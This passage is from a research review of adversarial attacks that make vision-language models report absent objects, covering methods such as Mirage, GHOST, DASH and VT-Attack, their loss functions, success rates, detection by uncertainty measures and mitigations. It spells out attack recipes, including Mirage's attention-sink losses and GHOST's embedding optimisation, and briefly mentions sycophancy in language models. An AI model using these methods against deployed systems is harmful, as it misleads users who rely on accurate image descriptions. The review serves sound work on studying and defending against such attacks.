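BCR is the only one of the four with a loss term that protects the rest of the image, so VIP may cause more invention by damaging the background. In one example, VIP hid a person near a bench and some pigeons, and the model added a fire hydrant and described the scene as an abstract painting. In another, the model described a coral reef as fireworks. If the language model had filled the gap with something that usually appears in a reef, it would more likely have named a fish. When the researchers masked or blurred chickens beside a fence, the model reported dogs or cows, which looks much more like filling in from context.

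The ablation is partial evidence against this objection. Guesmi and Shafique report that hallucination rose substantially when they removed either of the terms that tie the object's features to the background, so protecting the background is apparently not enough by itself to keep hallucination low. A cleaner test would be to add the same protective term to VIP and measure how much of the difference remained.

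VIP also changes the picture more visibly, although the budget was the same. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which 1 means identical, its InstructBLIP images scored 0.71 and BCR's scored 0.96. Visible noise could explain the description of an abstract painting, but it can't be the whole explanation for invention, because PRM's images scored 0.93 and had the highest invention rate on ImageNet. PRM makes features wrong across the image instead of suppressing an object, and on ImageNet this led to at least as much invention as the gap left by a suppressed object.

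Some of BCR's advantage may depend on what counts as invention. In the reef example, the model replaced the hidden object with a sea urchin. Guesmi and Shafique treat this as a plausible substitution rather than a hallucination, but by the three-part definition it is an induced hallucination if no viewer can find a sea urchin in the picture. They list such cases as a limitation of the method but don't report how often the substitutions occur.

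Finally, BCR's results suggest that hiding objects increases hallucination even when the attack is designed to leave no gap. When the researchers applied the losses to early layers, the attack hid 22% of objects and the hallucination rate was 7%. The figures were 41% and 11% for middle layers, and 91% and 18% for late layers. Overall, the experiment gives good reason to think that how an attack hides an object affects how much the model invents, but weaker reason to think that gaps are the cause.

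### Attention sinks

The attention-sink explanation starts from the text instead of the image. To produce each token, the language model assigns a weight to every earlier token, visual or textual, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, which add up to 1. Some tokens, called attention sinks, get large weights from nearly every later token although they mean little.

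A common explanation for attention sinks is that the model must assign its attention weights to some token even when no earlier token is relevant. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether sinks are purely structural or carry meaningful information about the whole input. Visual tokens can be sinks too. *See What You Are Told* (2025) suggests that VLMs inherit visual sinks from their language models, but leaves open how they emerge in training.

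*Mirage in the Eyes* traces the link between attention sinks and hallucination to training data. VLMs learn to answer questions from example answers, many of them written by another AI model. Wang and colleagues scored how well each sentence in these answers matched the image, and the match dropped after the first few sentences. The answers first describe the picture, then move on to summaries, trivial details and associations. For example, an answer about zebras in a zoo goes on to discuss the educational role of zoos. VLMs trained on such answers show the same drop in their own captions, and sinks tend to appear where the drop happens.

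The researchers also found that the internal vectors of sink tokens are more similar to the average vector of the whole input than other tokens' vectors are. They infer that a sink holds a compressed summary of the image and the question. Later words rely on this summary, which has lost much of the detail, instead of the visual tokens.

Other work supports a link between sinks and hallucination on ordinary images, but the evidence that sinks cause it is limited. *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) found that 88.4% of hallucination errors came within five tokens after a sink, defined as a punctuation mark or a conjunction such as "and". It does not report the same figure for correct words. Commas, full stops and "and" are so common in captions that a large share of correct words must also fall within that distance.

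*KVSmooth* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for invented content. When a token spreads its attention evenly over everything before it, its vector ends up close to the average of the context, and later tokens then attend to it heavily. These tokens tend to appear where the text changes topic, and the average is a poor guide to what should come next. In 200 images, the scores for objects absent from the image tended to be higher when attention was more even, but the researchers describe the correlation as weak.

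Their intervention is better evidence. They smoothed the vectors that the model stores for each token, most strongly for sink-like tokens, and a standard measure of hallucinated objects in captions fell from 41.8 to 18.2. A score that combines precision and recall rose slightly, so the captions didn't improve merely by mentioning less. But the method also smooths other tokens, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the sinks.

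### How the Mirage attack works

*Mirage in the Eyes*, which Wang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, describes an attack designed to create attention sinks. The attacker needs no target caption or target image. In each round, the model first describes the current version of the image.

The attacker first looks for the token in this description that is most likely to become a sink. Let $h_i$ be the vector of generated token i in a chosen late layer, and let $\bar h$ be the average vector of all the input tokens, both visual and textual. The attacker picks the token j whose vector is most similar to that average:

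$$j = \arg\max_i \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

The attention loss then rewards later tokens for attending to token j. If $a_{t,j}$ is the weight that token t gives to token j, the loss is in essence

$$L_{\text{attn}} = -\sum_{t \ge j} \log a_{t,j}$$

It falls as the weights on token j grow. The embedding loss makes token j more like a summary of the input:

$$L_{\text{emb}} = \max\big(0,\ \sigma - \cos(h_j, \bar h)\big)$$

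This loss falls to zero once the similarity reaches a preset level σ, after which making the summary more complete does not lower the loss further. Wang and colleagues set this limit because they want the sink to hold only partial and misleading information.

The attacker adds the two losses with equal weight and takes one PGD step to lower the total. The model then describes the new image, and the attacker searches for the likely sink again. The attack runs for 30 rounds. The chosen token can change between rounds, but it usually settles because the sentence structure becomes stable.

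In the breakfast example, the chosen sink was the word "items" at step 1, "is" at step 3, "hand" at step 10 and a punctuation mark at step 18. The theory predicts this shift towards meaningless tokens. But the false word "woman" at step 18 comes near the start of the caption, before any punctuation. A language model can't attend to tokens it hasn't yet produced, so a sink later in the sentence can't have caused this error. The perturbation must have affected the model in another way, most likely by changing what the visual tokens represent.

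This is only one example, but it shows why the attack's success doesn't confirm the theory behind it. The attack also raised hallucination in models using OPERA, a decoding method that penalises sink-like attention. That result is surprising if the attack works mainly through attention sinks.

### How much Mirage adds

Wang and colleagues asked four open VLMs to describe images in detail. The table gives the share of sentences that GPT-4 marked as hallucinated.

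| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 64.9% | 68.4% | 66.8% | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 60.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% | 5.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 64.6% | 6.5 |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.0% | 57.9% | 56.3% | 4.9 |

At the best budget for each model, the attack added roughly 5 to 6.5 percentage points to a hallucination rate that was already above 50%. This is about one extra false sentence for every four or five captions. A larger budget didn't always help the attack, and InstructBLIP and Shikra both hallucinated more at 5/255 than at 8/255. Taking the best of three budgets makes the gains look slightly larger than an attacker could count on.

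These figures are for beam search, in which the model compares several possible continuations as it generates text. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, the largest increases ranged from 3.7 points for InstructBLIP to 10.3 for Shikra. When the model sampled among likely tokens, they ranged from 6.9 to 8.7. The increase therefore occurs with all three decoding methods, though its size depends on the method.

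The high hallucination rates on clean images are partly due to the judge, GPT-4, which checked the captions against human annotations that don't cover everything in an image. Human raters found somewhat less hallucination but similar increases under attack, so the increases are more credible than the absolute rates.

### False details and replaced scenes

VT-Attack and Mirage can both make a model describe things that nobody chose, but Mirage's errors are harder for a reader to notice. After VT-Attack, the model describes a photograph of a dog as a person with a phone, and anyone who can see the picture will notice the mistake at once. Under Mirage, the model still describes the breakfast scene as a breakfast scene. The captions stay about as long as before, and GPT-4 still rated their fluency as high. The model adds errors such as a cup on the table or a bowl in someone's hand, which a reader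 who finds the rest of the caption accurate has little reason to check.

The attack is the obvious explanation when a caption about a dog turns into one about a phone, but not when a detailed caption mentions a cup that isn't there, which the model might have invented anyway. For each of the four models, Mirage's largest net gain equals only about 8% to 10% of the false sentences in the attacked captions.

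The attack may still cause more of the false content than that. If it removes one error and introduces another, the rate stays the same, but the new error is still an induced hallucination by definition. Finding such cases requires matching individual claims between the clean and attacked captions, but the published rates compare only totals.

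## Can a natural-looking image induce hallucination without pixel noise?

The attacks described so far keep every pixel close to its original value so that viewers don't notice the change. Other methods allow visible changes or use unedited photographs. They require only that the image looks ordinary and doesn't contain the object the model reports. Such images can mislead a VLM, but not all the resulting errors are induced hallucinations.

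### How GHOST edits an image

*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini et al., 2025) starts with a photograph that lacks a chosen object, such as a knife, and generates a similar picture in which a VLM reports that object. It adjusts the photograph's CLIP embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole image, instead of its pixels. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so the embedding of a knife photograph should lie near that of the phrase "a photo of a knife".

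For an embedding c, the loss is

$$L(c) = -\log p(\text{Yes} \mid q, \Pi(c)) + \lambda_{\text{clip}} \cos(c, t) + \lambda_{\text{reg}} \lVert c - c_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to answer yes to a question q, such as "Do you see a knife in the image?" At each step the attacker picks a new wording at random, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. The second term penalises similarity to t, the embedding of several descriptions of the object, and is meant to keep the method from simply drawing a knife. The third keeps c close to $c_0$, the embedding of the original photograph. The two λ values set the weights of these penalties.

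The first term needs an extra component because the VLM takes visual tokens from its own encoder as input and can't use a CLIP embedding. Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained a small network, the mapper Π, to predict these tokens from the CLIP embedding of the same image. The gradient can then pass from the answer through the language model and the mapper to c, so the attacker doesn't have to generate an image at every step.

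The mapper loses some detail. When Qwen2.5-VL answered from predicted tokens, GPT-4 gave its answers 76% of the score it gave answers from real tokens. For LLaVA-1.6, the figure was 55%.

For these two models, the optimisation stops once the probability of "yes" passes 0.8. If that doesn't happen within 100 steps, the attacker abandons the photograph. If it does, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, turns the embedding into a picture. The diffusion model starts from a partly noised copy of the original photograph, which preserves much of the layout.

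The attacker generates up to four pictures per photograph. A picture counts as a success if the VLM answers yes when given the actual picture, and if OWLv2, a grounding detector, doesn't find the object in it.

In the paper's main example, the original photograph shows a banana on a plate, and several VLMs correctly answer that there is no knife. The loss makes "yes" more likely while keeping the embedding close to the banana photograph and away from descriptions of a knife. In the resulting picture, the banana's stem resembles the edge of a knife, and all the models answer that there is a knife. A viewer can see the odd stem but still recognises a banana. This cue emerged when the diffusion model turned the new embedding into a picture, without the attacker specifying it or where to put it.

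### Success rates and transfer

The main test covered ten kinds of object from COCO. For each kind, the researchers took photographs that did not contain the object and kept the 1,000 that CLIP rated most similar to its name. They removed those in which the model already reported the object, leaving 9,423 photographs for Qwen2.5-VL. GHOST produced a misleading picture from 2,816 of them, or 29.9%. The rate was 28.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and 32.4% for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers.

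These rates are per starting photograph, and each photograph allowed several attempts. For Qwen2.5-VL, GHOST generated about 31,000 pictures, of which roughly one in eleven succeeded. The detector rejected 2,737, almost as many as succeeded, which suggests that the loss terms alone don't reliably keep the object out of the picture.

The pictures also misled models that GHOST hadn't optimised them for. GPT-4o reported the object in 66.5% of the pictures that had succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 58.6%. Yazdan Parast and colleagues conclude that different models share the same weaknesses. That is plausible, but the transfer results don't include how often GPT-4o or Gemini reported the object in the original photographs, so some of these yes answers may not be due to the edit.

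All these tests ask about the object by name, so they don't show whether a model would mention it in a caption.

### Searching for real photographs

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, look for unedited photographs that cause the same kind of error. Their method searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, and uses two kinds of query:

- **DASH-LLM** has a language model write 50 descriptions of scenes that suggest the object without containing it.
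- **DASH-OPT** starts from the same descriptions but generates an image from each. It then optimises the image so that the VLM answers yes while a detector finds no object.

For each query, DASH retrieves the 20 most similar images in the collection. It keeps those where the VLM reports the object but the detector's confidence is at most 0.1. It then retrieves 50 neighbours of each remaining image, applies the same tests and groups the results into clusters. A large cluster is evidence of a systematic error, since the model makes the same mistake on many similar images.

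Across 380 kinds of object and three VLMs, DASH found more than 950,000 images that induced hallucinations, grouped into over 19,000 clusters. Some errors have an obvious source. One VLM, PaliGemma, reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in photographs of empty mountainsides, and a fireboat in pictures of police water cannons. DASH-OPT found stranger cases, such as photographs of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard. Augustin and colleagues suggest that leopard-patterned beads may explain the confusion, although the beads in these photographs had no such pattern.

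*What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) searches over questions instead of images. For a fixed photograph, it looks for the absent object that a model is most likely to report as present. One of its strategies scores each candidate by how often it appears with the objects actually in the photograph and how much it looks like them.

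Augustin and colleagues also built a benchmark, DASH-B, from photographs that led both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B to report an object that wasn't there. Two people checked that the object was absent. The benchmark covers 70 kinds of object, with 1,341 photographs that lack the object and about as many that contain it. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered no for 77% of the photographs without the object, the best result among the models tested. Ovis2-8B scored 45%, compared with 95% on POPE.

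These scores show that a VLM can score high on POPE and still make many errors of this kind. They don't measure how often a VLM hallucinates on a typical photograph, because Augustin and colleagues selected photographs that had misled two models.

### Why the comparison on COCO is uneven

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also ran DASH on COCO and compared the results with GHOST's. For Qwen2.5-VL, DASH-LLM found 57 misleading images in a pool of 118,000, and DASH-OPT found 42. Both had a reported success rate of 0.1%, compared with 29.9% for GHOST.

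The two percentages measure different things. GHOST's rate is the share of photographs it can turn into misleading images, with up to four attempts each. DASH can't change photographs, so its rate is the share of the entire pool that it finds to be misleading. The pool includes images that are never shown to the VLM, because DASH's search retrieves only those closest to its queries.

COCO is also poorly suited to DASH. Augustin and colleagues took images that had misled PaliGemma and looked up the most similar images in COCO and in a larger dataset, Objects365. None of these caused the error. For instance, PaliGemma had reported a sausage in photographs of baobab trees, but not in the similar tree photographs from Objects365. Augustin and colleagues therefore searched a web-scale collection.

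Yazdan Parast and colleagues acknowledge that DASH was not designed to produce as many hallucinations as possible, and they present the comparison as a point of reference. They used COCO because they had no access to the search service for ReLAION-5B and computing the embeddings themselves was impractical. A fairer test would compare GHOST's images with the ones DASH-OPT generates as retrieval queries.

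### Training on the misleading images

Both groups tried to reduce hallucination by training a model on the images that had misled it. Yazdan Parast and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 3,000 generated pictures. Half were GHOST pictures with "no" as the correct answer, and half contained the object. Using generated pictures for both halves kept the model from learning that a synthetic look means "no".

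The model's POPE score rose from 88.7 to 93.2, and the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 3.8% to 2.9%. Its accuracy on general image questions barely changed (89.5 to 89.4), but its caption quality score fell from 72.8 to 71.5.

The POPE gain is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers trained several versions and reported the one with the best POPE score. They also used only POPE's random setting, which leaves out its adversarial questions. The improvement in captions is more informative, though small.

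Augustin and colleagues got a different result with PaliGemma. After fine-tuning on DASH images, its accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, but its POPE accuracy fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.4%. Training on one set of misleading images therefore doesn't guarantee fewer errors on another benchmark.

### Inserting, removing and lighting objects

An earlier method, by Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOHALLUSION*, edited scenes by pasting in objects or removing them. It used three strategies:

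- Abnormal insertion adds an object that doesn't fit the scene, such as a cooking pot in an office, to see whether the model overlooks it.
- Paired insertion adds one of two objects that usually go together, such as a coffee maker without coffee beans, and asks about the other.
- Correlated removal erases an object that the rest of the scene suggests and asks whether it is there.

Wu and colleagues report overall success rates of 97.7% on synthetic images and 98.7% on real ones. These figures are a poor measure of invented content because a case could succeed through a wrong answer or through inconsistent answers to different versions of a question, and the questions covered objects' positions as well as their presence. Abnormal insertion mostly tests whether a model misses an object that is in the image. The pasted objects also looked artificial, which the researchers list as a limitation.

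Removing content from an image still induces hallucination in much newer models. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from an object in a real photograph, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. They made 452 such edits and asked nine VLMs released in 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40% (MiMo v2.6 Pro) to 70% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the edited photographs, compared with 94% to 100% accuracy on the originals.

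Three people who didn't know which photographs had been edited correctly answered "not visible" for the edited ones 97.6% of the time. This somewhat overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had reworked any edit that a majority of these people got wrong. But 73 of the edits misled all nine models, and the models' wrong answers more often described the missing part as clearly visible than as hard to see.

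A visible change can also make an answer worse without suggesting any particular object. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) add a triangle of coloured light to a scene, which an attacker could project with a flashlight and a coloured sheet. They search for a position, size, shape and colour that make CLIP less likely to recognise what is in the image. On the resulting images, the caption scores of several older VLMs fell by about 15% to 28%. Zhao and colleagues call this severe hallucination, but, as with VT-Attack, a lower caption score doesn't show that the models invented anything.

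### Does the edit add the object?

If GHOST's edit to the banana had produced an actual knife, the model would be right to report one, so the researchers asked 40 people whether they saw the object in samples of the successful pictures. They answered yes in 13.7% of 1,607 responses to the pictures for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.0% of 1,590 responses to those for LLaVA-1.6. On control pictures that did contain the object, they answered yes 91.2% of the time.

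The 11% to 14% is hard to interpret because each picture received about three responses on average. The object could be plainly visible in one picture out of seven, or many more pictures could each have misled one viewer out of three. Some of the yes answers were probably mistakes, since people also missed the object in 9% of the control responses. The study doesn't give a yes rate for the original photographs, which would show how common such false alarms are.

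On the least favourable reading, in which every yes response represented a picture that contained the object, GHOST's success rate for Qwen2.5-VL would still be about 26%, down from 29.9%. The researchers also ran a test in which any of four detectors could reject a picture. GHOST then succeeded for 22.7% of 1,419 photographs covering five kinds of object, compared with 31.8% for the same five kinds in the main test.

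DASH has a similar problem, though its check included a category for ambiguous images. In a sample of ten images for each kind of object, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. GHOST's viewers could answer only yes or no, so its images may include ambiguous cases that the human check doesn't reveal.

GHOST also used a higher rejection threshold, discarding a picture only when the detector's confidence reached about 0.5, compared with 0.1 for DASH. This may partly explain why GHOST's pictures for Qwen2.5-VL misled Llama 3.2 in 65.8% of cases, while DASH's images misled it in 11% on average. Other possible reasons are that the methods covered different objects and that GHOST's edits may add stronger cues.

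Some of the published examples are clearly ambiguous. In one, Qwen2.5-VL answered that a kitchen photograph edited by GHOST showed the inside of a boat, citing a steering wheel. "Boat" is a reasonable guess if the edited image does contain a steering wheel. Augustin and colleagues labelled similar cases as ambiguous, such as interiors that could belong to an aeroplane or a train.

*PVFH-Bench* (2026) sets a stricter rule for look-alikes. The visible object must clearly belong to one category, and the category it resembles must not appear anywhere in the image. The banana would pass if viewers agree that the knife-like shape is a stem, but the boat interior probably wouldn't. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) similarly distinguishes what an object looks like from what it is when it tests whether vision models label face-like objects as human.

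The objection is more serious for GHOST's test of attributes and relations. GHOST edited 53 photographs to make the model agree with statements such as "the boat is near the shore", and succeeded for 55% of them. It used no detector and reports no human check for this test. An edit that moves the boat or the shoreline could make the statement true, so this result is weak evidence of hallucination.

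### Which of these errors are induced?

When viewers agree that the object is absent from a GHOST picture, the model's error meets all three parts of the definition of an induced hallucination, because the model answered no for the original photograph and yes for the edited one. For GPT-4o and the other transfer models, there is no comparison with the original. Many of their errors are probably induced too, but we can't tell how many from the published rates.

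The photographs in DASH and DASH-B expose natural hallucination, because nobody manipulated them to mislead a model. DASH-OPT optimises images but uses them only as search queries.

Removing an object or part is harder to classify. A model that reports a handlebar in the photograph of a bicycle without one is wrong, but it gave the same answer for the original photograph, where it was right. The edit didn't change the model's answer, so this isn't an induced hallucination by the three-part definition. It is closer to natural hallucination, since the model seems to report what such an object usually has. Paired insertion could induce hallucination, but only if the model said the second object was absent before the edit, and AutoHallusion's success rates don't show that.

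## How does induced hallucination differ from natural hallucination?

Natural hallucinations are typically plausible errors, such as reporting a handlebar on a bicycle that has none, rather than errors unrelated to the scene, such as reporting skiers in a photograph of a desk. Induced hallucinations include both kinds, so how much they differ from natural ones depends on the attack.

### Why models hallucinate on ordinary images

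Most explanations of natural hallucination involve language habits, objects that often occur together, or descriptions that go on too long.

A language model learns from text which words tend to go together, such as "banana" and "yellow". In their Mirage paper, Wang and colleagues describe a common view that VLMs hallucinate because they pair a powerful language model with a much weaker vision model, and then rely on these associations instead of the image. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) argues that as vision encoders improve, conflicts between such associations and the image cause a growing share of errors.

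The wording of a question can make hallucination worse. *When Prompts Override Vision* reports that a model reliably recognised objects that were present and rejected random absent ones, but tended to make mistakes about absent objects that suited the scene, especially when the question presupposed them. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes related tendencies in text-only models, including anchoring (relying too much on information in the prompt) and sycophancy (going along with the user's assumptions despite contrary evidence).

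POPE gives direct evidence about how co-occurring objects affect hallucination, because its settings differ in how the absent objects are chosen. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison as Cure*, ran it on eight VLMs with 3,000 questions per setting. LLaVA-1.5 answered 89.0% of questions correctly when the absent objects were random, but 79.8% when they were objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. All eight models did worse in the second setting, though the six newer ones lost only about 2 to 4 percentage points.

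Long descriptions cause errors because models imitate their training answers, which go on to describe details the models can't make out in the image.

Some natural hallucinations start on the visual side. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) lists a weak connection to the visual input among the causes, and notes that most mitigations target the language side. Its method compares a model's internal representations of real and edited images that share a caption. It uses the differences to find a few directions associated with visual errors, then removes them when the model answers.

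### Which of these causes an attack exploits

Some attacks exploit the causes of natural hallucination. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that delays the token that ends an answer, which makes answers about eight times as long. Longer answers can mention more objects that aren't in the image. Mirage instead promotes attention sinks. VT-Attack exploits language habits indirectly, by destroying so much visual information that the model relies on stock captions.

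Targeted attacks don't depend on most of the conditions that produce natural hallucination. If an attack makes the visual tokens of a dog photograph resemble those of a cat, the model can report a cat without a leading question or a long description. The target doesn't have to suit the scene either. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* paired its photographs at random, so co-occurrence can't explain why one model described the target in 41% of cases.

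Some details of an induced hallucination may still come from associations the model learned in training. In the potato-peeling attack that led a model to answer "banana", the perturbation probably introduced the peeling, but the choice of fruit may have come from those associations.

### Plausibility in the scene

Natural hallucinations usually suit the picture, and those under Mirage do too, such as an extra cup on a breakfast table. Other attacks vary. In the VT-Attack paper, Wang and colleagues show LLaVA's captions for one photograph of a dog lying on the ground after three different attacks:

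- An output-space attack produced "a small puppy sitting on a fence".
- An attack that moved the image away from its caption in CLIP's feature space produced "a cat and a dog playing together".
- VT-Attack produced "a person holding a cellphone".

The first two captions could pass for natural errors, since a cat is a likely companion for a dog. The third has nothing to do with the scene. Across 1,000 photographs, the average score for how well LLaVA's captions matched the images fell from 31.9 to 24.9 with the first attack, 23.2 with the second and 20.3 with VT-Attack. The examples suggest that false content becomes less plausible as an attack destroys more of the scene, but the researchers chose these examples. A lower score can also result from captions that leave things out or make no sense.

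### Stability when the question changes

Natural hallucination varies with the wording of the prompt. In *Poison as Cure*, Zhang and colleagues asked the eight VLMs for either "a short caption" or "a brief description" of 1,000 unaltered images. In every model, asking for a description produced more captions that mentioned absent objects. With Ovis1.6, the share of such captions rose from 6.3% to 14.5%, even though the researchers capped answer length.

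Attacks on the encoder seem less sensitive. In the VT-Attack experiments, Wang and colleagues tested Otter, another open VLM, with ten prompts for each of three tasks, and people checked the answers against the facts. The table shows the share of wrong answers on two of the tasks. One general question was "Is there a pen in the image?"

| Change to the image | Captions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
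| Slight random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| Output-space attack | 81.2% | 13.7% |
| VT-Attack | 91.4% | 71.5% |

On general questions, the output-space attack did little better than random noise, while VT-Attack kept most of its effect, probably because it changes the visual tokens, which the model uses for every question. By the same reasoning, a natural error that comes from misreading the image should persist across questions more than one that comes from a question's wording.

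This comparison is indirect because the Otter figures include every kind of wrong answer. A direct test would compare how often individual natural and induced false claims persist under the same rewordings.

### Signs of uncertainty

A user could spot induced hallucinations without seeing the clean image if models were less certain when an attack caused their errors. The perplexity results for VT-Attack seem at first to show this lower certainty. LLaVA's perplexity more than doubled under attack, and mPLUG-Owl-2's rose from 2.0 to 2.5.

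The rise in perplexity is measured against answers about clean images, most of which were presumably correct. The model might be just as uncertain when it hallucinates naturally. The size of the rise also depends on the attack. When the researchers used only the term that moves the image away from its caption, LLaVA's perplexity rose by only about a quarter. Some of LLaVA's answers under the full attack were nonsense, so the larger rise doesn't reflect hallucinations alone.

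*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* uses the same method to measure uncertainty for natural errors and adversarial images. It divides uncertainty into conflict, where the model has strong evidence both for and against something, and ignorance, where it has little evidence either way. For example, two people's reports on whether a light is on conflict if one is fairly sure it is on and the other is fairly sure it is off, but if neither has looked, the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

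The method uses the model's last layer, which turns a list of internal features into a score for every possible next token. It treats each feature as evidence for or against each token. If $e_j^+$ is the total evidence for token j and $e_j^-$ the total against it, then

$$\text{conflict} = \sum_j \eta_j^+\,\eta_j^-, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \sum_j \exp(-e_j^-)$$

where $\eta_j^+$ and $\eta_j^-$ are normalised measures of the support for token j and the opposition to it. Conflict is high when the same token has strong support and strong opposition, and ignorance is high when little evidence counts against any token. The score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

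The researchers tested how well each measure separates wrong answers from right ones in four VLMs. They reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would give 0.5. Predictive entropy, an older measure, is based on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

| Measure | Natural hallucination | Adversarial images |
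|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Ignorance | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.74 | 0.67 |

On average, conflict detects natural hallucination better than ignorance does, while the two new measures work about equally well for adversarial images. This pattern doesn't hold for every model. In InternVL2.5, ignorance detected natural hallucination better than conflict did (0.77 versus 0.61). In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, both measures worked better on natural hallucinations than on adversarial images.

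These values show how well a measure finds errors within each set, not how well it tells the two sets apart. To examine that, the researchers plotted the distribution of each measure. They found that adversarial images stood out most clearly among the four types of failure they studied, though the separation appeared only in certain layers of the language model.

Even this separation may have little to do with induced hallucination. The model was asked whether each adversarial image showed its true label, so the right answer was always yes and every clear error was a denial, which this report calls an omission. The natural set used different photographs, with questions about objects and relations, many of them absent. Any measure that was higher for "no" than for "yes" would seem to detect the adversarial errors very well, and one AUROC value did reach 0.999. A better experiment would ask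 whether an absent object is present and compare the false yes answers on clean and attacked images.

### Mitigations under the Mirage attack

Several methods reduce natural hallucination, and Wang and colleagues tested some of them against Mirage. Two of the methods change how the model chooses its words:

- OPERA looks for attention sinks during beam search and penalises continuations that depend on them.
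- VCD (visual contrastive decoding) also runs the model on a distorted copy of the image and lowers the probability of words that stay likely there, since they probably come from language habits.

The other three involve further training. "Less is more" teaches the model to stop before it runs out of things to describe, LRV-Instruction trains it on examples where the right answer is no, and LURE trains a second model to correct the first model's captions. The table shows the share of sentences that GPT-4 marked as hallucinated. The rows without mitigation give results for beam search.

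| Model and mitigation | Clean | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 59.6% | 62.4% | 65.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 50.3% | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 51.4% | 57.7% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Less is more | 43.7% | 47.7% | 52.8% |
| MiniGPT-4, none | 58.1% | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | 43.7% | 60.8% | 59.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | 67.2% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| MiniGPT-4, LURE | 48.6% | 59.4% | 60.0% |

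Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack defeated every mitigation and brought hallucination back to the level of an undefended model. The MiniGPT-4 results with OPERA fit this conclusion, since the mitigation's 14-point benefit almost disappeared at 5/255. But on LLaVA-1.5, OPERA's benefit was 9.4 points on clean images and still 9.2 points at 8/255, so the attack raised hallucination about equally with and without the mitigation.

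The fair baseline for the other methods is less clear, because they don't depend on beam search as OPERA does. With sampling and no mitigation, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in only 48.0% of sentences on clean images and 55.7% under attack at 8/255. VCD did worse than this both before and after the attack, so it may have had no benefit for the attack to remove. LRV-Instruction hallucinated more often on clean images than undefended MiniGPT-4 did with any of the decoding methods.

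VCD's rate still rose by 11 points at 8/255, the largest rise of any LLaVA-1.5 setup. This could be because VCD favours words that become less likely when the picture is distorted. Words that come from the real picture behave this way, but a false word made likely by an attack would too, if the distortion undoes the attack. The Mirage experiments didn't test this explanation.

Wang and colleagues also tried stopping each answer just before a sink appeared. This reduced hallucination, but it shortened the answers by 45% and lowered their quality score by 64%. Perturbed images still increased hallucination.

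OPERA may have failed on MiniGPT-4 because it was built for natural hallucinations and is less effective against induced ones. Its benefit on this model could also be so fragile that any noise would remove it. The researchers tested random noise only on undefended models, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

### Noise that reduces hallucination

Perturbations can also correct natural errors. In *Poison as Cure*, Zhang and colleagues describe visual adversarial perturbation (VAP), which optimises faint noise to make a model's answers more accurate. It chooses the perturbation δ to maximise, in essence,

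$$\lambda_1 S\big(f(x+\delta,q),\,f(x+\delta)\big) - \lambda_2 S\big(f(x+\delta,q),\,f(\bar x)\big) - \lambda_3 S\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(\bar x)\big)$$

f(x, q) is the model's answer to question q about image x, and f(x) is its output when the question is empty. $\bar x$ is a copy of the image with noise added to obscure it, S measures how similar two texts are, and the λ values are weights. The first term brings the answer closer to the model's unprompted description of the image. The other two move the model's output away from its output for the obscured copy, which presumably depends more on patterns learned in training than on the image.

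Gradients can't easily pass through generated text, so the researchers add small random changes to the image, measure how each affects the objective, and use the results to estimate how to adjust the image. No term in the objective contains the correct answer, so the noise can't simply encode it.

On POPE, VAP improved the accuracy of all eight models in all three settings, by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. InternVL2 improved most, from 82.0% to 84.8% on questions about objects that often occur together. Gaussian noise of the same strength gave worse results than VAP on every model. Increasing VAP's strength from 2 to 16 or more on InternVL2 reduced accuracy below that for the original images.

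The effect on captions was smaller. VAP reduced the number of captions that mentioned absent objects by one to nine per thousand. The researchers chose separate weights for each model, which may have improved the scores. The best evidence for the method is that accuracy rose in all 24 POPE comparisons, though some gains were only about ten questions in 3,000.

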